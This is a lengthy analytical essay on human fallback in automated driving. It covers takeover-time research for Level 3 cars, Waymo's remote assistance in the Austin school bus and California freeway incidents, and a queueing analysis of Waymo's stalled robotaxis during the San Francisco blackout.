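Few drivers have used such a system. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot, the first approved under Regulation 157, in Germany in May 2022 as an option on its S-Class and EQS saloons. It worked in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h, and a version released in 2025 raised the limit to 95 km/h. Nevada and California allowed it at up to 40 mph. BMW followed in 2024 with a 60 km/h system for the 7 Series.

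In January 2026 Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class, after weak demand and high costs, and turned to a Level 2 system that steers through city streets under the driver's constant supervision. It has said it wants to offer a successor that works at up to 130 km/h by the end of the decade. General Motors has announced an "eyes-off" system for the Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028. Approval under Regulation 157 does not settle a car's legal status everywhere. Great Britain keeps a separate list of vehicles that count as self-driving there, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*.

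The return to Level 2 raises a safety concern. Drivers must again monitor the car constantly, which failed in Tempe, and the automation is good enough to make them complacent.

### How long drivers take

Whether ten seconds is enough depends on what drivers are doing when the request comes. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested 26 drivers in a simulator. The drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system, and the car asked them to take over in non-urgent situations. At 70 mph they needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). Those reading were slower, and their times varied more.

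The driver who took 25.7 seconds may have been able to take over sooner. Nobody had given the drivers a reason to hurry, and a sensible person with time to spare finishes the sentence, puts the paper down and checks the mirrors. Eriksson warned against designing ordinary handovers around the short times measured in emergencies, because hurried drivers may swerve or brake harshly and endanger others.

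The largest collection of results supports this reading. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average take-over time in each experimental condition ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. The table shows how much the average changed when experimenters varied one factor at a time.

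| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer warning instead of a shorter one | 1.35 s slower |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, instead of alert with no other task | 1.19 s slower |
| Visual task with the hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Audible request instead of a purely visual one | 1.41 s faster |

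The figures for closed eyes and for audible requests each come from five studies or fewer. Holding a device delays takeover much more than looking at one, probably because the driver has to put it down and return his hands to the wheel. That is one reason to show films on the car's own screen, which the car can switch off. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, perhaps because older drivers are more cautious and respond promptly even when they don't need to.

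The effect of repetition is a reason to distrust many of the averages. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so they knew what a takeover request was and expected another soon, whereas a driver on the road may get a first real request after months without any.

Recent experiments have mostly kept this design. At Delft University of Technology, each participant in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) was asked to take over nine times, always seven seconds before a collision and between 30 and 60 seconds after the automated drive began. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) uses the same timing, with three traffic densities and three levels of a memory task. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) showed 42 people a countdown of 4, 8 or 12 seconds. *When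 Context Dominates* (2026) combines two kinds of hazard with three levels of mental load. These experiments can show which conditions make a takeover harder, but not what happens after an hour of boredom, because the participants don't wait long enough to get bored.

In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026), some participants played the puzzle game 2048 on a smartphone, trying to maximise their score, until the car warned them of roadworks 4 to 10 seconds ahead. The choice of warning times rests on earlier evidence that each extra second of warning lengthens the driver's response by only 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. If that holds, extending the warning from seven seconds to ten gives the driver a little over two more seconds to look around and act after taking control.

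Evidence from real roads is scarcer. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and cite an analysis of 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose average times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Because these times differ from the simulator results, the reviewers warn against applying simulator findings directly to the road. But the manufacturers' figures come from test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so they are little help in estimating how quickly a motorist absorbed in a film would take over.

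### Hands on the wheel

Researchers also disagree about when a takeover is complete. Some measure until the driver's hands return to the wheel or the driver presses a button, and others until the first deliberate input. Liang and colleagues use the second definition, typically a steering movement of more than two degrees or a brake pedal pressed more than a tenth of the way down. Studies they cite found that the time drivers take to get their hands and feet ready hardly changes from one situation to another. This suggests a reflex, and a driver can grab the wheel before understanding the reason for the takeover request.

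To drive safely, he must also work out which lane is closed, how fast the van behind is approaching and whether there is room to move over. Even a deliberate input does not prove that he understands the situation. Several studies in the meta-analysis found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental load responded quickly but dangerously, with severe braking or steering. In one early experiment, drivers given seven seconds still had a poor grasp of the traffic around them. Regulation 157's attention check is better than a sensor on the wheel, but a camera can only confirm where the driver's eyes are pointing. Of the five conditions, the check tests availability but provides little evidence of understanding.

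### The slowest drivers

As with airline crews, an average can hide the slow responders, who are the most likely to crash. Both reviews found that takeover times cluster at the fast end, with a long tail of slow ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution with a spread of 0.5, and that half of all drivers respond within 2.5 seconds. The mean is then 2.8 seconds, and about three drivers in 1,000 take longer than ten seconds. If the spread rises to 0.7, the mean rises only to 3.2 seconds, but about 24 drivers in 1,000 take longer than ten. A company that reported only the mean would show an increase of 0.4 seconds and leave out the more than eightfold rise in missed requests.

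A smooth curve also leaves out drivers who are asleep or have had a stroke, and an experiment with 40 alert volunteers will almost never include one. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from takeover times beyond the 99.999th percentile, and that their results cannot establish what length of warning is safe.

Liang and colleagues recommend that the car predict how long the driver will need to take over in the current traffic, then set the warning time to that prediction plus a safety margin. In the experiments they compared, researchers recommended warnings about six seconds longer than the average takeover time. A prediction could help a driver who is holding a phone in heavy traffic. But a driver who sees no problem ahead may mistake an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The car also can't lengthen the warning for a hazard it has only just detected.

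### Do motorists lose their skill?

Airline pilots who seldom fly by hand become less precise, but there is very little direct evidence that the same happens to motorists who use automation. To show it, researchers would have to measure people's driving before and after years of using automation, and compare them with similar drivers who did not use it. I know of no study that has done this with Level 3 cars, and it would have been hard to do because so few people have owned one.

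The existing studies measure changes in habits and attention rather than loss of driving skill. In a simulator experiment by Skottke and colleagues (2014), drivers who had just left an automated convoy followed the car ahead more closely than before. This habit carried over for a few minutes and could disappear by the next day. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars with driver assistance to 20 volunteers for a month. By the end, those with a system that also steered were more than twice as likely to show signs of not paying attention. The researchers did not test whether these volunteers had become worse at driving.

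Larsson and colleagues (2014), however, found that drivers experienced with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front, reacted faster than new users when another car cut in. The experienced drivers had probably learned what the system could not do.

Motorists should also lose skill more slowly than long-haul pilots, if they lose it at all, because automated lane keeping works only on motorways and its users still drive themselves through towns and car parks most days. People who learn to drive with automation from the start are a greater worry, as Bainbridge feared for the successors of her plant operators. Unlike pilots, motorists face no regular retraining or tests that would reveal a decline. For now, skill loss among drivers is a reasonable suspicion, so a safety case should rest on the better-documented problems of attention and slow responses.

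### Whether to keep the driver in the plan

Some engineers would stop using the driver as a fallback. Regulation 157 already requires the automation to handle anything urgent, so the driver is no help when a crash is imminent. In less urgent situations, the driver may make things worse by swerving. The driver's presence also gives the manufacturer someone else to blame, as happened to the operator in Tempe. On this view, manufacturers should sell a car as Level 4 within its limits if it can handle emergencies and stop safely, and should not invite drivers to look away if it can't.

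Defenders of Level 3 reply that a missed takeover request is tolerable if the minimal risk manoeuvre is good. In the formula from the first section, the manoeuvre lowers the probability that a human failure causes harm. The driver's main role is then to avoid unnecessary stops.

I find this reply convincing at 60 km/h in a traffic jam, where the cars behind are slow and close to stopping anyway. But at 130 km/h on an open motorway, a stopped car in a live lane is a serious hazard. Regulation 157 now provides for lane changes during the manoeuvre and lists the hard shoulder as a possible stopping place, but it also lists the car's own lane.

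Even rare misses add up across a large fleet. If 100,000 cars each spent 100 hours a year in automated mode and issued a takeover request every ten hours, they would issue a million requests a year. The fleet would make 3,000 unplanned stops a year if drivers missed three requests in 1,000, and 24,000 if they missed 24 in 1,000. Whether this many stops would be acceptable depends almost entirely on where the cars stop.

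A manufacturer can therefore keep the driver as a fallback, provided its safety case still holds when the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request. It may credit the driver with reducing the number of stops, at a rate measured on ordinary motorists taken by surprise, but it should not credit the driver with making a dangerous stop safe. A car that can't reach a shoulder or refuge by itself should not offer automated driving at 130 km/h on stretches where it could only stop in its own lane.

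## Remote assistance at Waymo: the Austin school bus and the California freeway ban

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, runs taxis that have no driver to answer a takeover request. When a car's software is unsure what to do, it can ask a remote assistant, who may be on another continent. In January 2026, an assistant gave a Waymo in Austin, Texas, a wrong answer about a school bus. In November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several cars had driven into lanes closed for construction.

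### One request, step by step

A request for help normally goes like this:

1. The car meets something its software cannot interpret with enough confidence, such as a half-blocked lane. It stays in control of itself while it waits.
2. It sends camera images and a question to an assistant.
3. The assistant replies with a yes or no, or suggests a lane or a path, as SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* describes.
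4. The software compares the reply with its own sensor data, decides whether to use it, and does any steering and braking.

A remote driver would steer and brake the car, but Waymo says its assistants "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle", according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). The small exception is an Event Response Team in the United States, which deals with crashes and other incidents and can prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph.

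In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, argues that the company makes too much of this distinction. He thinks a person who tells a car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. A reported Waymo mishap involved that kind of help. SAE's standard J3016 supports Waymo's label, since it counts a worker who identifies an empty bag in the road as an assistant. But a wrong answer can cause a crash just as a steering error can, so a safety case has to include the assistant's mistakes, whatever the job is called.

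### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up pupils. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms, which carry stop signs, were extended. Because the street has no central divider, drivers in both directions had to stop.

According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then drove past in the lane beside the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed on the Waymo's side of the road. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The car behind the Waymo followed, and there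 was no crash.

In terms of the five conditions, the car recognised that it needed help, an assistant was available, and the data link carried the reply. Understanding failed, because the assistant got a simple factual question wrong. The NTSB has not yet determined why. It has not published the images the assistant saw, so it remains possible that poor images contributed.

The answer came from an assistant in a suburb of Detroit, so the use of overseas staff cannot explain it. Waymo has assistants in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and politicians have concentrated on the Philippine staff. Ordinary network delay does not explain the answer well either. Waymo puts the median one-way latency to its American centres at about 150 milliseconds. A picture taken before the stop arms came out would probably have been several seconds old, because the car had already stopped for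 the bus and other cars had gone by before the answer came.

Waymo had already corrected a different cause of such incidents. In the autumn of 2025, some of its cars stopped for a school bus, then moved out of the way because their software determined that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle. The company traced this to a change in how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. It had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November, according to the *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) it submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. The update could prevent the software from making this error, but it didn't protect against a person telling the car that the bus's signals were off.

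In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus incidents it knew of had happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The agency wants to find out whether the update worked and what caused the later incidents. It would be useful to know how many of those followed a remote assistant's answer, since they need a different remedy.

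### Can the car reject bad advice?

Waymo told the Senate that its automation "can also reject [remote assistance] suggestions if it deems it appropriate". Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, said its car would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". These claims are believable when the car's own sensors can detect the danger, such as when an assistant suggests a path through a pedestrian.

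The Austin question was of another kind. The car asked because it was unsure whether the signals were active, so it had no firm view of its own against which to check the reply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software put the chance of active signals at 70 percent and treated assistants as right 99 times in 100. After a "No", the chance would fall to

0.7 × 0.01 / (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99) ≈ 0.023

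or 2.3 percent. Software built to trust its assistants that much would accept the answer, and in most situations it would be right to. The ability to reject advice is therefore weakest on the questions for which the car most needs advice.

A 2 percent chance of error is still too high for driving past a school bus, because passing one with its signals on could kill a child, while waiting unnecessarily wastes only a minute. Waymo could require stronger evidence before a remote assistant's answer lets a car proceed where it might be legally required to stop, and let a single assistant handle easy questions, such as those about plastic bags.

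A second assistant who has not seen the first reply could provide stronger evidence. If the two made mistakes independently, a second "No" would reduce the chance in the example to about one in 4,000. But two people looking at the same unclear picture may well make the same mistake. The second assistant should therefore have a different camera angle, and several seconds of video because a flashing light can be dark in any single frame.

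Bus-tracking data would be a better check because it doesn't depend on anyone's eyesight. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo could have used online bus-tracking software to steer its cars away from school buses. The same data could have contradicted the assistant by showing a bus at a stop on East Oltorf Street just before eight on a Monday morning. It would not prove that the lights were on, but it would be a good reason to keep waiting. Waymo could also program the car to stay put until its own cameras show the arms folded or the bus moving away, whatever an assistant says. Some cars would then get stuck behind broken-down buses and need a person's help.

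Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded the violations, which is largely why the public knows about them. The footage can help reveal a pattern afterward, but it cannot prevent a violation. According to Koopman, the school district asked Waymo to stay off the roads while buses were running, and the company refused. Waymo would have lost some morning and afternoon rides, but a pause would have protected the children whether the software or the remote assistant was at fault.

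### What seven companies told Senator Markey

On 3 February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox with 14 questions about their remote staff. His office published the findings on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. Markey's office suspects that the cars depend on people more than the companies admit. The refusals are poor evidence for that, because a company might also want to hide a low figure from competitors, but they do prevent outsiders from estimating the risk. To use invented numbers, if 4,500 cars each asked two questions a day and assistants got one in 1,000 wrong, they would give nine wrong answers a day, most of them harmless. At twenty questions per car, they would give ninety.

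The type of question matters as well as the number. Psychologists have found that people searching for a target miss it more often when it seldom appears. If nearly every "is this a school bus with active signals?" prompt were a false alarm, assistants might start answering "No" out of habit. Companies could measure this by mixing in old images whose answers they already know.

Half of Waymo's assistants work abroad and need only a local driving licence. All assistants at the other six companies hold American licences, except a few at Motional who cannot get one because of a physical disability. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) replies that the company checks every assistant's driving history and criminal record, and tests them for drugs and colour blindness. Markey's office reasonably points out that traffic rules vary between countries, but its data cannot show that the overseas staff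 make more mistakes, because nobody has published error rates by location.

The companies gave these latencies, all one-way. A dash means that the senator's report gives no figure.

| Company | Typical latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, overseas centres | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | – |
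| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |

Markey's office compares these delays with research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no study or federal standard has set a limit for remote assistance. The extra tenth of a second to reach the Philippines hardly matters when a car has stopped to wait for an answer. The figures mix averages with Waymo's medians, and neither shows how often a connection is very slow. Several companies said that cars are often designed to pull over if they cannot reach an assistant in time. This is a sensible precaution, provided the car can find a safe place to stop without help.

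Latency matters most at Tesla because its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla gave no latency figure. In a letter quoted by techyes' *Robotaxi remote assistance markey investigation waymo tesla* (2026), it called remote driving a "last resort" that is always limited in scope and duration. The low speed reduces the danger because a car at 10 mph moves about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, enough to hit a pedestrian standing close to the bumper but not to cause a pile-up.

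When the report came out, Markey also asked NHTSA to investigate the industry's use of remote staff, and his office said he was preparing a bill.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

In Austin, the car requested remote assistance, but a car that mistakes a closed lane for an open one has nothing to prompt such a request.

Waymo's cars made this kind of mistake several times in the spring of 2026. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company described six events in Phoenix in April in which cars failed to recognise signs closing a ramp and drove past them into planned construction zones. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo said the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. In the second case a car might detect the cones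 and still choose the wrong path, without the uncertainty that would trigger a request for remote assistance.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when it detects a possible one. It also improved its handling of planned closures and made remote assistants better able to help a car that has already entered a zone. Waymo began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

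The recall report does not record whether any of the cars consulted remote staff, before or after they went in. The promise of more remote help suggests that the existing help was inadequate, but does not prove that nobody was asked. Timing would have been a problem in any case. A car at 65 mph covers about 145 metres in five seconds, and that would be fairly quick for a person to receive an image, understand it and reply. The Austin car could wait for an answer while stopped, but a car on a freeway would have to ask well before it reached the cones or slow down in fast traffic.

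Incidents involving closed freeway lanes continued after the June changes, with eight between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to the recall documents described by Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo has not said how many freeway miles its cars drove in that time, so it is impossible to tell whether the incidents had become rarer.

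In one of the November cases, three Waymos entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. On 6 November another Waymo met a traffic break on Interstate 280, in which police cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold back traffic, for example while somebody clears debris. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. The Waymo tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder before an officer blocked it.

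On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The restriction applies to both its deployment and driverless testing permits, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). A DMV spokesman told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering construction zones where people were working (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026). He also cited the traffic break and said earlier restrictions and corrections had followed similar incidents in May.

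The reasons the DMV gave publicly concern what the cars did. Neither those reasons nor the published descriptions of the November recall mention remote staff. It would be a mistake to blame the assistants for these incidents, or to assume that the cars never contacted them.

Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide, though it still tests on them with specialists behind the wheel. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that it had been driving on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas. The company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". Before it can return to California freeways, it must satisfy the DMV that its system reliably detects and responds to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

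On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns the closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the freeway events and is still working on a permanent fix. The other recall followed a collision and concerns intersections where a police officer directs traffic by hand. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a car had followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for this problem on 6 November.

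### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo's overall record is nonetheless very good. The company says its driverless cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 percent fewer crashes that cause an injury.

Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano explained the company's method in a 2025 paper covering 56.7 million driverless miles. They calculated Waymo's crash rate per mile at each level of severity and compared it with a rate for human drivers in the same cities, estimated from police crash records and traffic data. They adjusted the human rate to account for the parts of each city where Waymo drives and for minor crashes that go unreported. The comparison covered only surface streets, not freeways. If the latest figures also rest mainly on street driving, they are weak evidence about the freeways from which California has barred the cars.

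Waymo chose the method and did the analysis, but it must report its crashes to NHTSA, so outsiders can check part of it. An error in the human benchmark would have to be very large to overturn the result. If human drivers had only half as many serious crashes as Waymo estimates, its cars would still have 90 percent fewer than human drivers.

An average over millions of ordinary miles can still hide poor performance in a rare situation. Suppose that encounters with stopped school buses account for one in 10,000 of human drivers' serious crashes, and that Waymo's cars crash in those encounters at 100 times the human rate. That would add only about 1 percent of the overall human rate to Waymo's total, turning a 95 percent reduction into a 94 percent reduction. The crash figures also leave out near misses, so the miles driven by the car that passed the bus in Austin count as crash-free.

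Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars have been perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at obeying school bus signals. But five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on 12 January had human drivers. To settle how the two compare, Waymo would have to publish how many stopped school buses its cars meet and the share they pass illegally, along with the same share for human drivers.

The crash rates also measure the cars and their assistants together. They are good evidence that the combination has worked well on city streets, given how many assistants Waymo had on duty and how many requests for help its cars were sending. They cannot show how the cars would do with fewer assistants, or with assistants who made more mistakes. To find out, Waymo would need to record what each car was about to do before the assistant replied, and count how often the assistant prevented an error and how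 often the assistant caused one, as happened in Austin.

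## The San Francisco blackout: too many requests for too few remote staff

Waymo's good crash record comes mostly from days when its remote assistants could answer within seconds. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, and by early evening Waymo's cars were sending requests for help faster than its assistants could answer them. Robotaxis sat at dark intersections with their hazard lights on, and a few delayed fire crews, an ambulance and buses.

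### From the substation fire to the suspension of service

A fire at a substation owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the local power company, caused the blackout. The times below come from two filings to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses driverless passenger services. One is by Waymo (2026). The other is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which the agency submitted also on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

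| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cope |
| 2:18 p.m. | Firefighters set out for the substation and find a Waymo in the way |
| 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own sites have lost power |
| 5:00 p.m. | Requests for help begin to rise far above normal |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, and a stopped Waymo blocks it |
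| 5:32 p.m. | Fire crews set out for a fire in Chinatown, and a Waymo blocks one of them |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |

Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. In *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, Waymo wrote that it had adopted these checks as a precaution in its early days and had not yet adapted them to its much larger fleet. It attributed the backlog to a spike in requests caused by the number of dark signals. Nightfall may also have made the intersections harder to judge, since the sun had set a few minutes before five.

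Waymo kept carrying passengers for almost an hour after the surge began. Its incident response manager, Sam Cooper, later told the city's supervisors that the company did not cancel trips immediately because its protocol is to get riders safely to their destinations, The Voice of San Francisco reported. PG&E had also predicted that power would return sooner than it did.

Suspending the service did not clear the streets. The city received most of its reports of stopped robotaxis between 6 and 8 p.m. Mayor Daniel Lurie sent Waymo's co-chief executive five text messages in three hours about the stranded cars, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026). She replied at 8:24 p.m. that all the locations were clear.

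The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. In Chinatown, a dispatcher who phoned Waymo at 5:43 about the car blocking the fire crew was still on hold ten minutes later. But the backlog cannot explain the car near the substation, because firefighters had to move it more than two hours before requests surged. The city also recorded seven cases of Waymos blocking public transport, one of which delayed a vehicle by 41 minutes.

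Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder line 31 times that day, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. State law now requires companies to connect such callers to a person within 30 seconds. Waymo had some warning of this weakness from another emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without an effective response. The company dealt with that problem only after the mayor texted.

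The blackout would have strained the city even without robotaxis. Dispatchers received about 40 percent more emergency calls than on an average day, and most had nothing to do with Waymo. The SFMTA acknowledges that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

### How many cars stopped

In January Waymo refused to tell the CPUC how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets, according to *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026). Three weeks later it disclosed that 829 of its cars had operated in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more.

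SFCTA (2026), the county's transport planning agency, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but that is the number of stops. At most 829 cars can have stalled, with an average of nearly two long stops each. Some stops had ordinary causes, such as a congested merge. The CPUC counts a stop when a car cannot proceed without outside help, but Waymo says it can't always tell whether the help was necessary.

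On the same day, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been only about one long stop for every 4.4 crossings. But a car that waited ten minutes for an answer and then drove on counts as a successful crossing. Traffic can also jam when most cars get through, because a single stopped car holds up the traffic behind it.

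In more than 96 percent of the long stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Somebody fetched the car in the remaining stops, which numbered at most 63, and some of those cars had parked out of the way of traffic. In KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), a Waymo spokesman gave a similar count of 62 cars retrieved by the company's own crews and tow trucks, plus two moved by first responders. The county agency counted at least 63, and the SFMTA, working from the rounded percentage, inferred as many as 64.

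The disagreement about first responders matters more. Waymo says it knows of two cars that first responders moved, while the city has records of at least four incidents in which they moved cars. The city's figure is more credible because it comes from the people who moved the cars. It may also be too low, since crews busy with an emergency may not report every car they move.

### Why 70 assistants might or might not be enough

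In February 2026 Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. The number on duty on the evening of the blackout may have been different.

The ratio of 43 cars to one assistant does not show whether 70 assistants are enough, because assistants don't each watch 43 cars. Each request goes to whichever assistant is free. Seventy people could easily handle one short request a day from each of 3,000 cars, but not one every five minutes.

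According to Waymo's letter to Congress, which Senator Markey's office published, assistants answer only the types of request they are certified to handle, so not all 70 can help with every problem. The 70 also include the Event Response Team, which is also busy during a blackout. However, the cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before anyone answers. Waymo plans its staffing from records of requests by city and time of day, and from the trips and mileage it expects. This is sensible for a typical Saturday evening, but it would not predict a blackout.

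A simple queue calculation shows how much these details matter. Suppose N cars each run for Z minutes between requests, each answer takes an assistant S minutes, and m assistants are all constantly busy. Together, the assistants give m/S answers a minute. Each car repeats a cycle in which it drives for Z minutes, waits W minutes for an assistant and spends S minutes being helped, so the fleet makes N/(Z + W + S) requests a minute. Once the queue has settled, the two rates are equal, and the average wait is

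W = N·S/m − Z − S

Waymo has not published the real figures, so this example assumes 1,000 cars, five minutes between requests from each car, half a minute per answer and 70 assistants. The average wait is then about 1.6 minutes, and about 230 cars are waiting at any moment. Halving the number of assistants to 35 makes the average wait more than five times as long, at about 8.8 minutes, with about 615 cars waiting.

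The formula applies only when every assistant is busy. Suppose the same 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour on a normal day. About eight assistants are then busy on average, and the formula gives a meaningless negative wait. In practice a car would hardly ever wait, whether the company had 70 assistants on duty or 35. Months of quick answers on normal days therefore can't show which of those staffing levels would be enough in a blackout.

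Growth can also use up the margin unnoticed. If the fleet in the example grows by half and the staff does not, the wait during the emergency rises from 1.6 minutes to 5.2. Waymo says its cars need help less often per mile as the software improves, but the margin has to cover how often they request help when something has gone wrong everywhere at once. The February ratio is also out of date. Waymo (2026) reports that its cars had driven 270 million autonomous miles by September, compared with 127 million in the letter to Congress. The company's November recalls covered 4,488 cars.

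### One power cut, several failures

The blackout was another common-cause failure. It made the cars send more requests for help and left them waiting for remote staff to respond. It also cut power at Waymo's own sites and filled the roads with traffic, which would have slowed any crew sent to retrieve a car. In terms of the five conditions for a working fallback, the cars detected that they needed help, but no qualified person was available in time.

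A power cut can also disable mobile phone masts, and some people suspected that the cars had lost contact with their remote assistants. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, raised this possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, but he called it speculation and said he had not asked Waymo about its backup connections. The evidence published since points to a shortage of staff time. Waymo describes a backlog of requests, which could only have formed if requests were getting through. Some cars may still have lost their connection in places, and nobody has published the data that would rule this out.

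Smith suggested two other explanations. The cars might have rejected the advice they received, or Waymo might have managed its queue badly, a problem he had seen elsewhere in the industry. Waymo later told the supervisors that it had created a triage system for operational problems, which is consistent with a badly managed queue but doesn't prove there was one.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist, told Fortune (2025) soon after the blackout that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software. Later details mostly support him, although the software and the management are hard to separate. It was reasonable for a single car to request confirmation, but Waymo needed to work out what would happen when hundreds of cars did so within an hour.

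### Ways to keep the queue short

The table compares the remedies using the same formula. It shows how much each quantity in the example would have to change, with the others held fixed, for the 70 assistants to keep up.

| Quantity | In the example | Enough to keep up |
|---|---|---|
| Time between a car's requests | 5 minutes | 6.7 minutes |
| Time per answer | 30 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Assistants on duty | 70 | 91 |
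| Cars on the road | 1,000 | 770 |

A company would want some margin beyond these values, since requests arrive in bunches. But fairly small changes are enough, because a queue forms only when demand exceeds what the staff can handle.

The easiest remedy is to reduce the number of requests, which a software update can do for every car. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, argued that letting the cars go without the extra check could have resolved the jams. Removing the check is risky, however, because it sometimes prevents a mistake. Waymo could use its logs to see how often assistants agreed with the car at dark signals. If they almost always did, the checks were causing delay for little benefit.

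Triage means answering the most urgent requests first, so that a car blocking a fire engine can get help before one parked at the kerb. It doesn't give the assistants more time, but it can also shorten the jam if they first answer the cars that are blocking others. Smith noticed that some of the stranded robotaxis were doing this, and a blocked car can't use an answer until the car in front has moved.

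Reserve staff have to be ready quickly, because Waymo went from a surge in requests to suspending its service in less than an hour. In the example, Waymo would need 21 more assistants, all with the right certificate. Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor, criticised the company for relying on people in the Philippines during a San Francisco emergency. But distance also helps, because a local blackout or earthquake can't cut the power to an office in Manila or Michigan. Waymo told the supervisors that it can add assistants as demand rises, but did not say how many.

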